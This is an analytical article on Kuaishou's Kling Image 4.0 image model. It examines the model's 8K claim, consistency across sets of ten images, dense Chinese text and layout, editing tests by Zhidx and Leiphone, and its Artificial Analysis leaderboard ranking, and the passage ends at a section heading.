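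SenseTime presented this model, SenseNova U1 Pro, on 18 July 2026. In the launch text, published by 千龙网 as *大模型范式里程碑！商汤科技旗舰级“SenseNova U1 Pro”正式发布* (2026), SenseTime promises native resolution of up to 8K that can withstand inspection in print and at exhibitions. *商汤开源SenseNova U1.5-Lite-Preview* (钟, 2026) reported that the model was still in an invitation-only test in early August. By 21 September the official version was available in SenseTime's Raccoon app and to business customers through an API, 毕 reported for Zhidx (智东西) in *公众号插图、秋招物料、潮玩设计，实测商汤SenseNova U1 Pro* (2026). The next day, eight weeks before Kuaishou's launch, TechNode reported the news in English in *SenseTime releases SenseNova U1 Pro image model with up to 8K output* (2026).

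Kuaishou could object that the two companies mean different things by 8K. 曾 (2026), in *商汤科技发布旗舰级SenseNova U1 Pro*, describes SenseTime's showpiece as an ink-painting scroll four times as wide as it is high. If "8K" refers to the width of such a scroll, the image would measure 7,680 × 1,920 pixels, or 14.7 million in total, less than half of the 33 million in a standard 8K frame. Kuaishou may therefore have been the first to sell native 33-million-pixel images, but it would have to publish its own pixel dimensions to make that case. The claim as worded in the English release is most likely wrong.

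Native 4K is available for free in SenseTime's SenseNova U1.5 Lite, an open model with 8 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *SenseTime open sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output* (August 2026).

Researchers were generating 8K images almost two years before Kling Image 4.0. FreeScale dates from December 2024, and Qiu and colleagues describe it as the first method to enable text-to-image generation at 8K. They measured quality only up to 4,096 × 4,096, so their evidence for 8K is a gallery of selected pictures. They also mention an earlier system, BeyondScene, that made 8K pictures of people but needed a pose as additional input. FreeScale enlarges its drafts, so it isn't a clear precedent for native generation.

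Work on models trained at high resolution is a better comparison. Diffusion-4K generated 4K images directly in 2025. In *UltraFlux*, Ye, Fei and Zhu (2026) trained a model on a million 4K images and found that they had to solve three problems together: how to encode each token's position, how to compress the picture, and how to train the model. In May 2026, six months before Kuaishou's launch, Chen and colleagues generated images at 8K and then at 10,240 × 10,240. Their results had obvious faults, so a company that offered dependable 8K generation would still be doing something new.

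## How does one prompt produce ten matching images?

A storyboard or an advertising campaign needs several matching images. Generating them separately rarely works, because anything the prompt leaves open can change. If a user asks ten times for "a young woman in a grey coat on a station platform", the images will probably show ten different women. The coat may have four buttons in one image and six in the next, and the platform may change from tile to concrete.

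Kling's previous model let developers generate either separate pictures or a connected set. Alibaba Cloud's *Kling*, a reference page for Alibaba customers using Kling 3.0, says that pictures in an ordinary batch share only a similar style. In "storyboard" mode, the characters, scenes and story carry over from one picture to the next. Kuaishou promises this kind of continuity for sets of up to ten images in Kling Image 4.0.

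The ten images also have to differ from one another. *CANVAS* (2026), a paper on storyboards, explains that when a model generates each frame independently, characters change appearance, places look different when the story returns to them, and objects don't reflect what has happened to them. If a character tears up a letter in the fourth picture, the letter has to stay torn in the fifth. The model therefore needs to keep track of what the story has changed as well as what should stay the same.

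### What Kuaishou says about planning

According to the press release on LiveNews.co.nz, Kling Image 4.0 interprets the whole brief and plans the set before varying the framing, camera angles and content. 杨's Chinese version adds that the model infers the kind of set needed from the user's instruction, then applies "director thinking", e-commerce design thinking or presenter thinking. The last column below shows what this might mean for the shop owner's teapot.

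| Task | What the model plans, according to 杨 | Possible pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Division into shots, shot sizes, pacing | Kitchen at dawn; a hand filling the pot; steam in close-up; two people drinking |
| Product series | Viewing angles, arrangement of selling points | Front view; spout in close-up; lid and handle; pot on a laid table |
| Presentation | Page structure, levels of information | Title page; origin of the design; materials; prices |

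"Director thinking" is a marketing phrase, and Kuaishou hasn't explained the mechanism behind it. The simplest possibility is that the model writes a description of every picture before generating any of them. *Why Settle for One?* (2025) presents a method of this type, which rewrites the request in a structured form and then generates the images, taking the whole set into account. A plan for the teapot might have a shared part (red clay, short spout, oak table, morning light) and a separate line for each picture.

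Kuaishou hasn't said whether users can read or change the plan before generation starts. That option would be useful, because correcting one line of text takes much less time than regenerating ten images.

### Methods for keeping a set consistent

A written plan alone can't keep a face the same across images, because a description such as "oval face, brown eyes, short black hair" fits millions of people. The images also have to share visual information, and researchers have found several ways to make them do so.

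One way is to generate the pictures in a shared context. *Match-and-Fuse* (2025) builds on the observation that ordinary diffusion models produce coherent pictures when they generate several on the same canvas. Attention probably explains much of this, since it lets a face in one corner influence a face in another. The drawback is lower resolution, because ten pictures on a 4K canvas have about 830,000 pixels each, fewer than a 1,024-pixel square.

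*Match-and-Fuse* gets around this by generating pictures jointly in pairs and combining the results across the set. Linking all ten pictures in a set to one another would take 45 pairs. The method starts from existing pictures and keeps their layouts, so it suits restyling ten product photographs better than inventing a story.

An autoregressive model could share context more directly. The first picture's tokens would still be in the sequence when the model started the second, so it could refer to the face it had just generated. But the sequence grows quickly: eight images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels fill Emu3.5's sequence limit, and ten standard 8K images would need about 1.3 million tokens at the same patch size. Kling would need much stronger compression to fit a full 8K set in one sequence, or it could generate the set at a smaller size and enlarge each picture afterwards.

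A second method uses reference images. *DreamShot* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates storyboards from several pictures of the characters, which the model uses for every shot. It builds on a video diffusion model, a sensible choice because video models learn from footage where a person stays the same while the camera moves. Kuaishou has its own video models and could have done something similar, though it hasn't said so.

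A fixed reference also stops small errors from accumulating. Suppose each picture copies the face from the one before, and each copy adds an independent random change of the same average size. These changes add up with the square root of their number, so after nine copies the tenth face differs from the first by about √9 = 3 times the error of a single copy. If all ten pictures copy the same reference instead, any two differ by only about √2 ≈ 1.4 times that error, no matter how far apart they are in the story.

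A third method stores each subject's features and passes them from picture to picture. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026) calls this store an identity memory. *CANVAS* retrieves visual anchors from earlier shots for places and objects as well as people. If the story returns to the station platform in the ninth shot, the model can look up how it appeared in the first.

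Both systems also generate several candidates for each frame and automatically select one. The identity-memory system scores candidates on how well they match the character's identity, the requested attributes and the text, while *CANVAS* uses questions and answers to check continuity. Selection can remove many bad frames, but with four candidates per frame, a ten-picture set requires forty generations.

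### How researchers measure consistency

*Infinite-Story* (2025) follows a common procedure, with 200 sets of prompts and up to 1,500 images. For identity, it works roughly like this:

1. A program cuts out the subject and replaces the background with random noise. Without this step, two strangers on the same beach could look like a good match.
2. A neural network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
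3. The program compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity, (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|). The result is 1 when they point in the same direction.
4. It averages the results over the pairs in a set.

Researchers call this score CLIP-I when the network is CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. They often also report DreamSim, which measures visual difference, so lower is better. A third score, CLIP-T, compares each image with its own prompt, so a model that repeats one picture scores lower on it.

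The differences between methods can be tiny. *ReDiStory* (2026) reorganises the prompt without retraining the model and compares its results with those of an earlier method, 1Prompt1Story.

| Measure | 1Prompt1Story | ReDiStory |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-I (higher is better) | 0.9117 | 0.9149 |
| DreamSim (lower is better) | 0.1993 | 0.1952 |
| Generation time | 23.21 s | 23.64 s |

That is an improvement of about 0.4% on the first measure and 2% on the second, which the researchers call modest. They also show examples where 1Prompt1Story's subject gradually changes as the frames become more varied, while their own method keeps it more consistent. It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether a viewer would notice the difference. CLIP-I covers the whole figure, so the score can probably stay high when the coat and hairstyle match but the nose is slightly different.

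A consistency score can also be high when the images' styles don't match. *Only-Style* (2025) examines a measure used for style consistency, based on embeddings from a network called DINO. The researchers deliberately generated the same subject in clashing styles, such as a bear in Scandinavian folk art and then as a tribal tattoo. These sets scored about as high as sets of different subjects in one style. When the researchers also kept the bear's identity fixed, the score came close to those of the leading style-matching methods.

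*Why Settle for One?* scores image sets separately on identity, style and logic. Identity matters most for a set about one character, and logic matters most for pictures of a process, such as the stages of a recipe. Kuaishou hasn't published any such scores for Kling Image 4.0, so the evidence of how well its images match comes from people looking at them.

### Zhidx's three sets

毕 asked for ten images from each of three short outlines. The first, "Midnight Train", is a suspense comic in which a young woman waits alone at a metro station late at night and picks up a red ticket. When the last train arrives, she sees herself, ten years older, standing in the carriage. The images presented the story in a clear order and mixed distant shots, near shots and close-ups. The heroine's clothing and general appearance stayed fairly consistent.

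The plot tests identity unusually well, because the older woman has to be recognisably the same person without looking identical. 毕 doesn't say whether the images achieve this. Readers can't easily judge, because the article shows all ten frames in one picture of 1,080 × 816 pixels, which leaves fewer than 90,000 pixels for each frame.

The second set is a comedy about a programmer working overtime. His body stays at the desk while his mind travels to the seaside, a snowy mountain, the desert and space, until a message about a bug brings him back. The settings should change completely while the man stays the same. 毕 found the places distinct and the pacing reasonably varied, but thought some shots looked plastic. 毕 doesn't mention whether the man's face stayed the same across the images, which is the hardest part of this task.

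For the third set, 毕 requested a documentary about a valley in Xinjiang, photographed from different angles between early morning and sunset. The light changed from cold tones in the morning to a bright midday and then a deepening blue in the evening. Aerial views, wide shots and details shared one photographic style. The set is good evidence that the model can control colour and framing, but weaker evidence that it kept the same valley. Checking that would require matching particular ridges and bends in the terrain across angles, which 毕 doesn't report doing.

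### Leiphone's film storyboard

Leiphone gave the model more to work with. Its tester uploaded a still from the film *Portrait of a Lady on Fire* and asked for a storyboard about two women who meet again by the sea and burn a letter that was never sent. The sequence ran as follows:

1. A distant shot shows both women on the coast.
2. In a medium shot, one hands the other an envelope.
3. The envelope fills the frame.
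4. A close-up shows a woman's face as she looks down at the letter.
5. The bonfire from the film still appears.
6. After further shots, the set ends with a distant view of the women on either side of the fire.

The still's dark clothing and firelight appeared throughout the set, as did the overcast coast, blue dusk and rocks. The tester was especially impressed by the move from the handover to the envelope and then to the face, as a film editor might cut to direct attention to the letter. The outline didn't specify any of those shots, so they are the best public evidence that the model does some planning.

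However, the faces changed slightly between shots, and some actions didn't connect naturally. Leiphone also doesn't describe an image of the letter burning, which is the main event of the story. If the model left it out, a director would consider that a bigger fault than a slightly altered face.

Leiphone calls the result a draft, which seems fair. Small changes in a face matter little in a storyboard a film crew uses to discuss camera positions, but much more in ten finished advertisements with the same actor.

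Clothing, palette and shot variety held up well in these tests, but faces were less reliable. Clothing and palette are easier to describe in words than faces, so a written plan may account for much of the success. Neither tester generated the same story as ten separate images or ran it through Image 3.0, so we can't tell how much the new set function contributes. Neither tried a presentation, and the closest each came to a product series was a long sales page.

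### The ten-image limit

Ten images is only one more than Kuaishou already offered with Image 3.0 Omni. According to that model's API page, Kling AI's *Omni Image Generation*, developers can request a series of two to nine images, with four as the default, or choose "auto" to let the model set the number.

Some of the planning also predates Image 4.0. Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 Omni User Guide* (2026), from February, includes a prompt that supplies one picture and asks the model to predict what happens next in six frames. Another supplies a reference picture and a short motto about ordinary days, and asks for a five-panel storyboard. In August, Kling AI's *Kling Image 3.0 Omni* (2026) promised that characters and surroundings would "remain identical" across a series. That promise was almost certainly too strong, because three months later Leiphone still found small changes in faces generated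 by the newer model.

The longer prompt limit may matter more than the increase from nine images to ten. Image 3.0 Omni's API accepts 2,500 characters, or about 280 for each image in a set of nine, which is fewer than 50 English words. Kling Image 4.0 accepts 15,000 tokens, or about 1,100 words for each of ten images. A director could specify the lens, the lighting, and every actor's costume and position in each shot, provided the model follows such long instructions.

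Rivals' limits are hard to compare because the companies count different things. ByteDance's API for Seedream 4.0, a model from September 2025, allowed up to 15 images in a connected set, but reference images counted towards the total. OpenAI's image API has allowed up to ten images per request, but each is a separate attempt at the same prompt.

| Model | Limit per request | Type of output |
|---|---|---|
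| Kling Image 4.0 | 10 | Connected set |
| Kling Image 3.0 Omni | 9 | Connected set or separate images |
| Seedream 4.0 | 15, including references | Connected set |
| OpenAI's GPT Image 1 | 10 | Separate images |

Newer versions of the rival models may have different limits, but ten wasn't a record even in 2025. A long storyboard exceeds all of these limits. Someone who needs 30 frames from Kling would have to make three sets and use pictures from the first as references for the others. Neither test continued a story into a second set, where the faces could drift again.

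## How well does it write text, lay out pages and make edits?

Posters and product pages need text, which is unusually hard for image models because it has to be exact. Most of a picture, such as the outline of a leaf, only has to be roughly right, but one wrong digit changes a price. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of dense English and Chinese text, makes the same point about phone numbers, form fields and program code, where one wrong character can ruin the whole entry.

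### Why image models misspell words and misplace things

Some spelling errors start with how the model processes the prompt. A common word such as "teapot" may reach the model as a single token, a number that carries no information about the word's letters. The model then has to learn the spelling from training pictures that contain the word. Some developers add a second text encoder that reads the prompt byte by byte, which preserves the spelling.

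Chinese is even harder. English needs 52 letter shapes, while China's official list of standard characters has 8,105, of which about 3,500 are common. A token can identify a character without describing its strokes, and the rarer characters seldom appear in training pictures. Some characters also look similar. 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") differ only in which of two horizontal strokes is longer, so a small drawing error can change the meaning.

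Layout errors have a different cause. A menu with twenty dishes needs each price beside the right dish. A word processor enforces this with a table, but an image model has only learned what menus tend to look like. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a chart that would pass a spelling check but has its data in the wrong place. The open model Boogu-Image drew the requested figures of 2.0% and 0.5% perfectly, but attached them to inflation instead of GDP growth.

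More text makes all of this worse for most models. *UltraText Bench* has 432 prompts at three levels of difficulty. An AI judge rates each picture from 0 to 100, mainly on whether the text is correct, complete and legible. The column headings give the average number of characters per prompt at the easiest and hardest levels.

| Model | English, 490 | English, 2,387 | Chinese, 395 | Chinese, 744 |
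|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (low quality setting) | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.6 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 86.5 | 42.9 | 89.5 | 49.9 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (high quality setting) | 97.3 | 77.2 | 39.2 | 18.2 |

GPT Image 1.5 rendered 2,387 English characters far better than 395 Chinese ones. Its successor has almost no trouble with either, so the best models can now render dense Chinese text. Training probably matters as much as the script, since Boogu-Image's base version scored higher in Chinese than in English at the hardest level (83.2 against 57.7), though with different and shorter prompts.

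The near-perfect scores need some caution, because the judge gave top marks to a picture with degraded small characters. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues used a stricter method, in which a program transcribes the text in the picture, compares it with the required text and deducts points for anything wrong, missing or extra. GPT Image 2 scored highest of the nine models, with only about 71 out of 100. Some of their prompts are much longer, up to 8,423 characters, so the 71 isn't directly comparable with the 99, but the 99 alone would still lead a buyer to expect too much.

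The same team also tested whether adding text damages existing information. They kept four facts the same in each of 12 scenes while raising the total text from 256 to 1,024 characters. Accuracy on those facts fell by 12.6 points for Seedream 5.0 Pro and 22.9 for Boogu-Image, but hardly changed for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro. In one of Seedream's menus, 12 yuan per skewer became 12 yuan per portion. A clean short poster is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a long page, and there are no published results for Kling Image 4.0 on either.

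### How much text is 2,000 characters?

The 2000字 in 杨's launch text almost certainly means 2,000 Chinese characters, but the limit for English is less certain. Chinese word processors usually count an English word as one 字, so the figure could in principle allow 2,000 English words. Until Kuaishou explains how it counts, the safer assumption for English-speaking customers is the limit of about 330 words implied by the English release on LiveNews.co.nz.

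A 2,000-character Chinese text would be nearly twice as long as the longest Chinese prompt in *UltraText Bench*, which has 1,079 characters. It should fit within the prompt limit of 15,000 tokens, since it would take up a few thousand at most.

The size of the picture matters more. Suppose the text covers half of the image, and each token again covers a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. With 2,000 characters, each one gets:

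| Image | Patches per character | Space per character, with margins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1 | 16 × 16 pixels |
| 4K | 8 | 46 × 46 pixels |
| 8K | 32 | 91 × 91 pixels |

Most Chinese characters become illegible below about 16 pixels, and at that size the model would have to get all of a character's strokes right with a single token. At 8K, the same character has 32 patches. Dense text may therefore be a better reason to use 8K than landscapes, provided the model uses the extra pixels to draw cleaner strokes. Kuaishou hasn't said which output sizes support the full 2,000 characters.

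### Posters and product pages

The most demanding public test of Kling's lettering is a magazine poster that 毕 made for Zhidx. The brief asked for a poster about people and machines working together, in cream, cobalt blue and orange-red, with a giant headline, an office illustration and about 400 characters of Chinese body text. The model put the headline, body text and illustration in separate areas, with a clear order of importance. 毕 thought the layout lacked some design flair, and didn't say how many of the characters were wrong.

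That number matters because two wrong characters in 400 would take a minute to fix with the editing tool, but twenty would mean setting the text again in ordinary design software. 毕's description fits either case.

The complaint about flair applies to other image models too. *DesignTaste* (2026) gave image models the briefs behind award-winning designs and had an AI model score the results. On 100 poster briefs, GPT Image 2 averaged 75.1, compared with 78.3 for the award-winning posters, and the human design won 75 times. ArtArk, another model, averaged slightly higher than the award winners. The study didn't test Kling.

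毕's other posters had much less text. The model turned product photographs of trainers, a watch and a laptop into three advertisements with clearly different colours, layouts and lettering. It also made two art posters, one of a miniature city inside a cup of coffee and one of an orange-red glass sculpture representing sound. The second included exhibition details in Chinese and English. 毕 praises the compositions but doesn't report checking the words.

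Leiphone also got good results on posters with short texts. Its tester considered one for the idiom 画地为牢 (confining yourself within a circle drawn on the ground) almost ready to publish. On a summer camping poster, the lettering blended into the scenery and needed only light checking. The model seems to be good at short decorative titles, although it has few chances to make a mistake in a title of four characters.

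A long-form product page combines all these tasks. Chinese shopping sites commonly present a product's photographs, selling points and specifications in one tall picture that customers scroll through on a phone. 毕 uploaded a photograph of a laptop and asked for such a page, including close-ups, usage scenes and technical specifications. The model organised the material into distinct sections with a consistent style. The copy in the article is 1,080 pixels wide and 10,249 pixels tall.

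A photograph can't show how much memory a laptop has, and 毕 mentions no specification sheet, so the model may have made up the figures in that section. The article doesn't compare them with the real machine.

Leiphone's test shows how far this can go. For the sweet potato page, the tester supplied only the photograph and a one-sentence request for a design in the style of an Apple launch. Kling Image 4.0 supplied the rest:

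- a brand, "ROOTS 根薯系列" (roughly "Root Potato Series"), with a logo and a green and off-white colour scheme
- a slogan about a crisp reddish-brown skin and a molten golden centre
- a serving suggestion with neatly plated slices
- a story about the sunny hills where the potato grew
- instructions for storing and reheating it

The design is impressive and would save a small shop a lot of work. The tester was most surprised that such a vague request produced a complete visual concept. Leiphone warns that the origin and product details may be inaccurate. This understates the problem, because the request didn't include the potato's origin. A seller would have to check every such claim before publication.

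The small explanatory text was also less clear than the headings, as expected from the arithmetic above, because small characters get the fewest pixels. On a food page, this small text includes the ingredients and storage instructions. Leiphone had said it would use this page to test how the model handles longer text, but it gives no character count and doesn't mention whether the small print contained wrong characters.

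### Fonts, edits and layers

Users can choose from 70-odd preset fonts or upload a sample of lettering. Uploading a sample is especially useful in Chinese, because a complete font needs thousands of characters and takes a long time to design. A shop could upload ten characters in a hand-painted style and ask for a headline made of different characters. The model would then have to apply the style to strokes that aren't in the sample. Leiphone describes this function and shows a result, but doesn't measure how closely the lettering matched a sample.

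Both reviews tested the model almost entirely in simplified Chinese, with a few English titles, so there is no independent evidence yet of how well it writes the other five of its seven announced languages. French, German and Arabic aren't among the seven, though the model may still be able to write some text in them.

Both testers got good results when changing text in a finished picture. 毕 replaced the font and some of the words on a poster and called both changes quite precise. Leiphone reworded its idiom poster and added a second line, and found that nothing else in the picture had changed.

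That is harder than it sounds, because an edit normally means generating a whole new picture, and the background can shift slightly even when the user wants to change only one word. A program can prevent this by combining the two versions:

final image = m × new image + (1 − m) × old image

Here m is 1 for each pixel inside the selected text area and 0 everywhere else, so the old pixels outside the selection stay exactly as they were. Kuaishou hasn't disclosed whether Kling copies the old pixels this way or reproduces the rest of the picture very closely. A designer can check by stacking the two versions in an image editor and setting the upper one to "difference" mode, which turns unchanged areas black.

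Larger edits were less tidy. 毕 asked the model to edit a picture from the video game *Phantom Blade Zero* by dressing its hero in Bruce Lee's yellow and black suit and replacing his sword with nunchaku. The face, hair, pose and surroundings were supposed to stay the same. The new suit fitted the look of the game and the nunchaku suited the pose, but some details were rough and the model changed more than it should have. This edit is much harder than changing a headline because a costume has an irregular outline and the new fabric has to fit the body and match the lighting.

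毕 also had the model redraw a wedding photograph in several art styles while keeping the couple and five guests in place, and move an actor from a green-screen studio to a city at night and to Jurassic Park. The model preserved the main composition and poses in both cases. 毕 doesn't say whether all seven wedding faces remained recognisable.

According to the English release, users can edit text and images on separate layers in long pages. This could be the most valuable text feature, depending on what Kuaishou means by a layer. In ordinary design software, a text layer stores the letters and the program draws them with a font file, so users can correct a typo by typing and the letters are always well formed. If Kling's layers work this way, many of the spelling problems in this section become easy to fix. If the text layer is only a picture of the words on a transparent background, the model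 still has to draw every correction. Neither review reports trying the layers, and the release doesn't say whether users can export them to other software.

### What BizGenEval measures

Leiphone's article introduces the launch by citing a benchmark, BizGenEval, to show that image models still struggle with commercial design. *BizGenEval* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and three Chinese universities, tested 26 models on slides, webpages, posters, charts and scientific figures. It used 400 prompts, 20 for each combination of these five types and four skills: layout, text, knowledge, and control of attributes such as colour, shape and number.

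Each prompt has ten easy and ten hard yes-or-no questions, 8,000 in all. One prompt asks for an infographic with a row of seven pink tiles, each with a specified icon. Its questions include whether there are exactly seven tiles and whether the fourth shows a head in profile. An AI model answers the questions, and its answers matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time.

The scoring is deliberately harsh. For each set of ten questions,

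score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of errors)

so a picture that fails five of the ten hard questions gets zero for them. The paper reports these scores out of 100, and the table shows the hard questions.

| Model | Layout | Attributes | Text | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 72.2 | 65.6 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 76.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 68.4 | 57.4 | 83.4 | 64.6 | 68.5 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 67.6 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 41.8 | 48.8 |
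| GPT Image 1.5 | 51.6 | 25.8 | 40.4 | 26.0 | 35.9 |
| Emu3.5 | 30.4 | 14.2 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 13.2 |

Nano Banana Pro did best, scoring 76.7 on the hard questions and 93.7 on the easy ones. It failed only a little over one hard question in ten, but the penalty lowered its score further.

On the hard questions, most of the 26 models did best at layout and scored close to zero on text and knowledge. Leiphone follows the researchers in naming precise layout and attribute control as the main weaknesses, which is true of Nano Banana Pro. Attribute control is the more general problem of the two. For example, a model may produce an attractive infographic with six tiles instead of seven.

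Qwen-Image did well on older, simpler tests of objects and long text but scored 2.8 on BizGenEval's hard questions. Unified models had no clear advantage, since Emu3.5 and HunyuanImage 3.0 both scored about 13.

The paper dates from March 2026, well before Kling Image 4.0, and doesn't test Kling's earlier image models either. *UltraText Bench* and *TextCanvasBench* also include no Kling models. Kuaishou's best independent result for design is third place for interface design in Artificial Analysis's ranking, which doesn't count wrong characters.

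Scores have risen since March. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) lists GPT Image 2 at 83.2 and presents a system in which a language model directs an image generator. The system scored 86.0 with GPT-6 as the language model, but only 64.7 with a Nemotron model and the same image generator. This 21-point difference suggests that careful planning can matter as much as drawing ability. Kuaishou also advertises planning functions for Kling Image 4.0, and BizGenEval would be a good way to test them.

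### The missing error rate

Searches in early December 2026 found no error rate for Kling Image 4.0 at 400 characters, at 2,000 or at any other length. The usual measure would be simple to calculate:

character error rate = (wrong + missing + extra characters) ÷ characters requested

Small error rates add up over a long page. If the model gets 99.9% of characters right and its mistakes are independent, a 400-character poster will be flawless 67% of the time and a 2,000-character page 14% of the time. At 99.99%, the figures rise to 96% and 82%. Real mistakes probably cluster in small print and rare characters, so some pages would have no errors and others would have several.

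A design team could get a useful estimate of the error rate in an afternoon by generating 20 posters, each with 400 characters of the team's own copy, and counting the mistakes in all 8,000 characters. A person should do the final count, because AI models sometimes read a badly drawn character as the correct one.

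## How does it compare with other image generators?

The best-known rankings of image generators record which of two pictures people prefer, which is a less exact comparison than counting the wrong characters in an image's text. Kuaishou says that Kling Image 4.0 is sixth on one of these rankings, the Artificial Analysis image leaderboard, ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and Meta's Muse Image, and third for interface design. These places are plausible, but Kuaishou hasn't published a score, a margin of error or the number of votes. The voters also judge pictures that are far too small to show 8K detail.

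### Blind votes and Elo scores

For the text-to-image ranking, according to Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, a vote works like this:

1. The firm picks an English prompt. It spreads its prompts evenly over ten uses, such as advertising or interface design, and nine abilities, such as lettering or lighting.
2. Two models each generate one square image from the prompt, so nobody can choose the best of several attempts.
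3. An evaluator sees both pictures in random order, without the models' names. Short hints explain what to look for.
4. After a minimum viewing time, the evaluator picks the better picture. Only then do the names appear.

The editing ranking works the same way, except that both models start from the same picture and instruction. According to Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, the votes come from a panel recruited through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for studies, and from members of the public who voted before 2026.

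Artificial Analysis converts the votes into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Here d is A's score minus B's. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* with 1195 points, and Grok Imagine Image 2.0, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was fourth with 1153. With OpenAI's model as A, d is 42 and 10^(−42 ÷ 400) is about 0.785. The formula then gives 1 ÷ 1.785, which means about 56% of voters would prefer OpenAI's picture to SpaceXAI's.

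| Opponent of GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | Opponent's score | Gap | Predicted votes for Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1189 | 6 | 51% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1153 | 42 | 56% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1124 | 71 | 60% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 1079 | 116 | 66% |
| Kling Image 3.0 Omni | 915 | 280 | 83% |

Seedream 5.0 Pro ranked 15th but would still win about a third of the votes against the leader. A difference of several places can be hard to notice in everyday use.

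Artificial Analysis calculates scores from all the votes at once using a Bradley–Terry model, rather than updating them after each result as chess ratings do. The model finds the scores under which the recorded votes are most likely. The overall level of the scores is arbitrary, so the firm fixes one open model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1000 and scores the others relative to it.

Each score also has a margin of error. Sunburst's score of 1195, based on 13,645 votes, had a 95% margin of ±9 points, so its true rank could have been second, behind OpenAI's own Flare. Only 13 points separated the models in seventh to twelfth place, so the best of them would be expected to beat the worst in about 52% of votes.

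A new model's score has a wider margin of error because it starts with fewer votes. When votes are split almost evenly, one percentage point equals about 7 Elo points. With 1,000 votes, the margin on the win rate is about 3 percentage points, so the margin on the score would be at least 22 points. In September, a sixth-placed model with that margin could have had a true rank of tenth. Artificial Analysis shows newly added models to voters more often, which narrows the margin faster, but without Kling's vote count we can't tell how reliable its sixth place is.

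### Checking the sixth place

The September rankings predate Kling Image 4.0 by seven weeks, so they can't confirm where it ranks. They show the models it had to beat and how far behind Kuaishou was. The table lists each company's highest-ranked text-to-image model, except for Kuaishou, for which it lists the newest.

| Company | Model | Text to image | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1st (1195) | 1st (1181) |
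| SpaceXAI | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 4th (1153) | 10th (1106) |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2.6 | 5th (1148) | 3rd (1135) |
| Google | Nano Banana 2 | 6th (1124) | 8th (1108) |
| Meta | Muse Image | 7th (1112) | 6th (1117) |
| Alibaba | Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 14th (1088) | 17th (1076) |
| ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15th (1079) | 11th (1106) |
| Kuaishou | Kling Image 3.0 Omni | 90th (915) | 58th (956) |

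Kling Image 3.0 Omni, released in February 2026, ranked below Kuaishou's Kolors 2.1 from July 2025, which was 78th with 943 points. Rising from 90th to sixth within one generation would be a very large improvement. Kuaishou did better at editing, where the standard Kling Image 3.0 ranked 45th with 1000 points.

The three accounts of Kuaishou's claim differ in detail. The English release on LiveNews.co.nz says only that "Kling Image 4.0 Preview" holds a leading position in both text-to-image and editing, and ranks third in text-to-image for interface design. 杨's Chinese account gives the sixth place and a lead over "Nano Banana", without saying which one. The omission matters because four Google models had that name in September, with scores from 986 to 1124. Laguilles specifies Nano Banana 2.1, which wasn't on the September list, and adds Muse Image to the comparison.

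None of them specifies whether Kling is sixth for text-to-image or for editing. Either would fit the September rankings, because five models ranked above both Muse Image and the best Google model in each. Text-to-image is more likely, because the Chinese text then mentions the third place for interface design, which the English release lists under text-to-image.

If that is right, and the same five models are still ahead, Kling Image 4.0 should score between 1112 (Muse Image) and 1148 (MAI-Image-2.6). Voters would then choose it over Kling Image 3.0 Omni about 76% to 79% of the time, and choose Sunburst over it about 57% to 62% of the time. The estimate is rough because the firm replaces some of its prompts every month and new rivals may have changed the order.

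Image generators that rank high soon after release don't always stay there. In June, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was a new entry on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* and ranked third with 1265 points, level with GPT Image 1.5. By the end of September, it ranked 28th, 85 points behind GPT Image 1.5. Another new entry, an agentic version of NVIDIA's Cosmos3, fell from fifth to 48th.

Some of that fall probably comes from changes to the ranking itself. Since the June version, Artificial Analysis has reorganised its prompts and revised its statistics, and GPT Image 2 has dropped from 1339 points to 1171 while staying ahead of nearly everything else. Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared directly. But the change in HiDream's position relative to GPT Image 1.5 is too big for a new scale to explain, so the choice of prompts and voters evidently matters a lot.

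#### The "Preview" label

Artificial Analysis lets people vote on previews of models before launch, so Kuaishou could quote a ranking on the day it released the model. Kuaishou hasn't said whether the preview is identical to the model customers now use.

Small differences in how a company runs a model can affect its score. In September, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 scored 944 in its open version and 985 when served through Tencent Cloud. That 41-point gap is about as large as the one between first and fourth place.

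HunyuanImage 3.0 also illustrates why outside votes are preferable to a company's own comparisons. Tencent's evaluators found it about level with ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 in September 2025. Artificial Analysis gave Seedream 4.0 a score of 1028, which implies it would win 56% of votes against the Tencent Cloud version and 62% against the open version. Tencent's result wasn't necessarily wrong, since the prompts and evaluators were different, but a buyer relying on it would have expected the models to be closer.

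#### Third place for interface design

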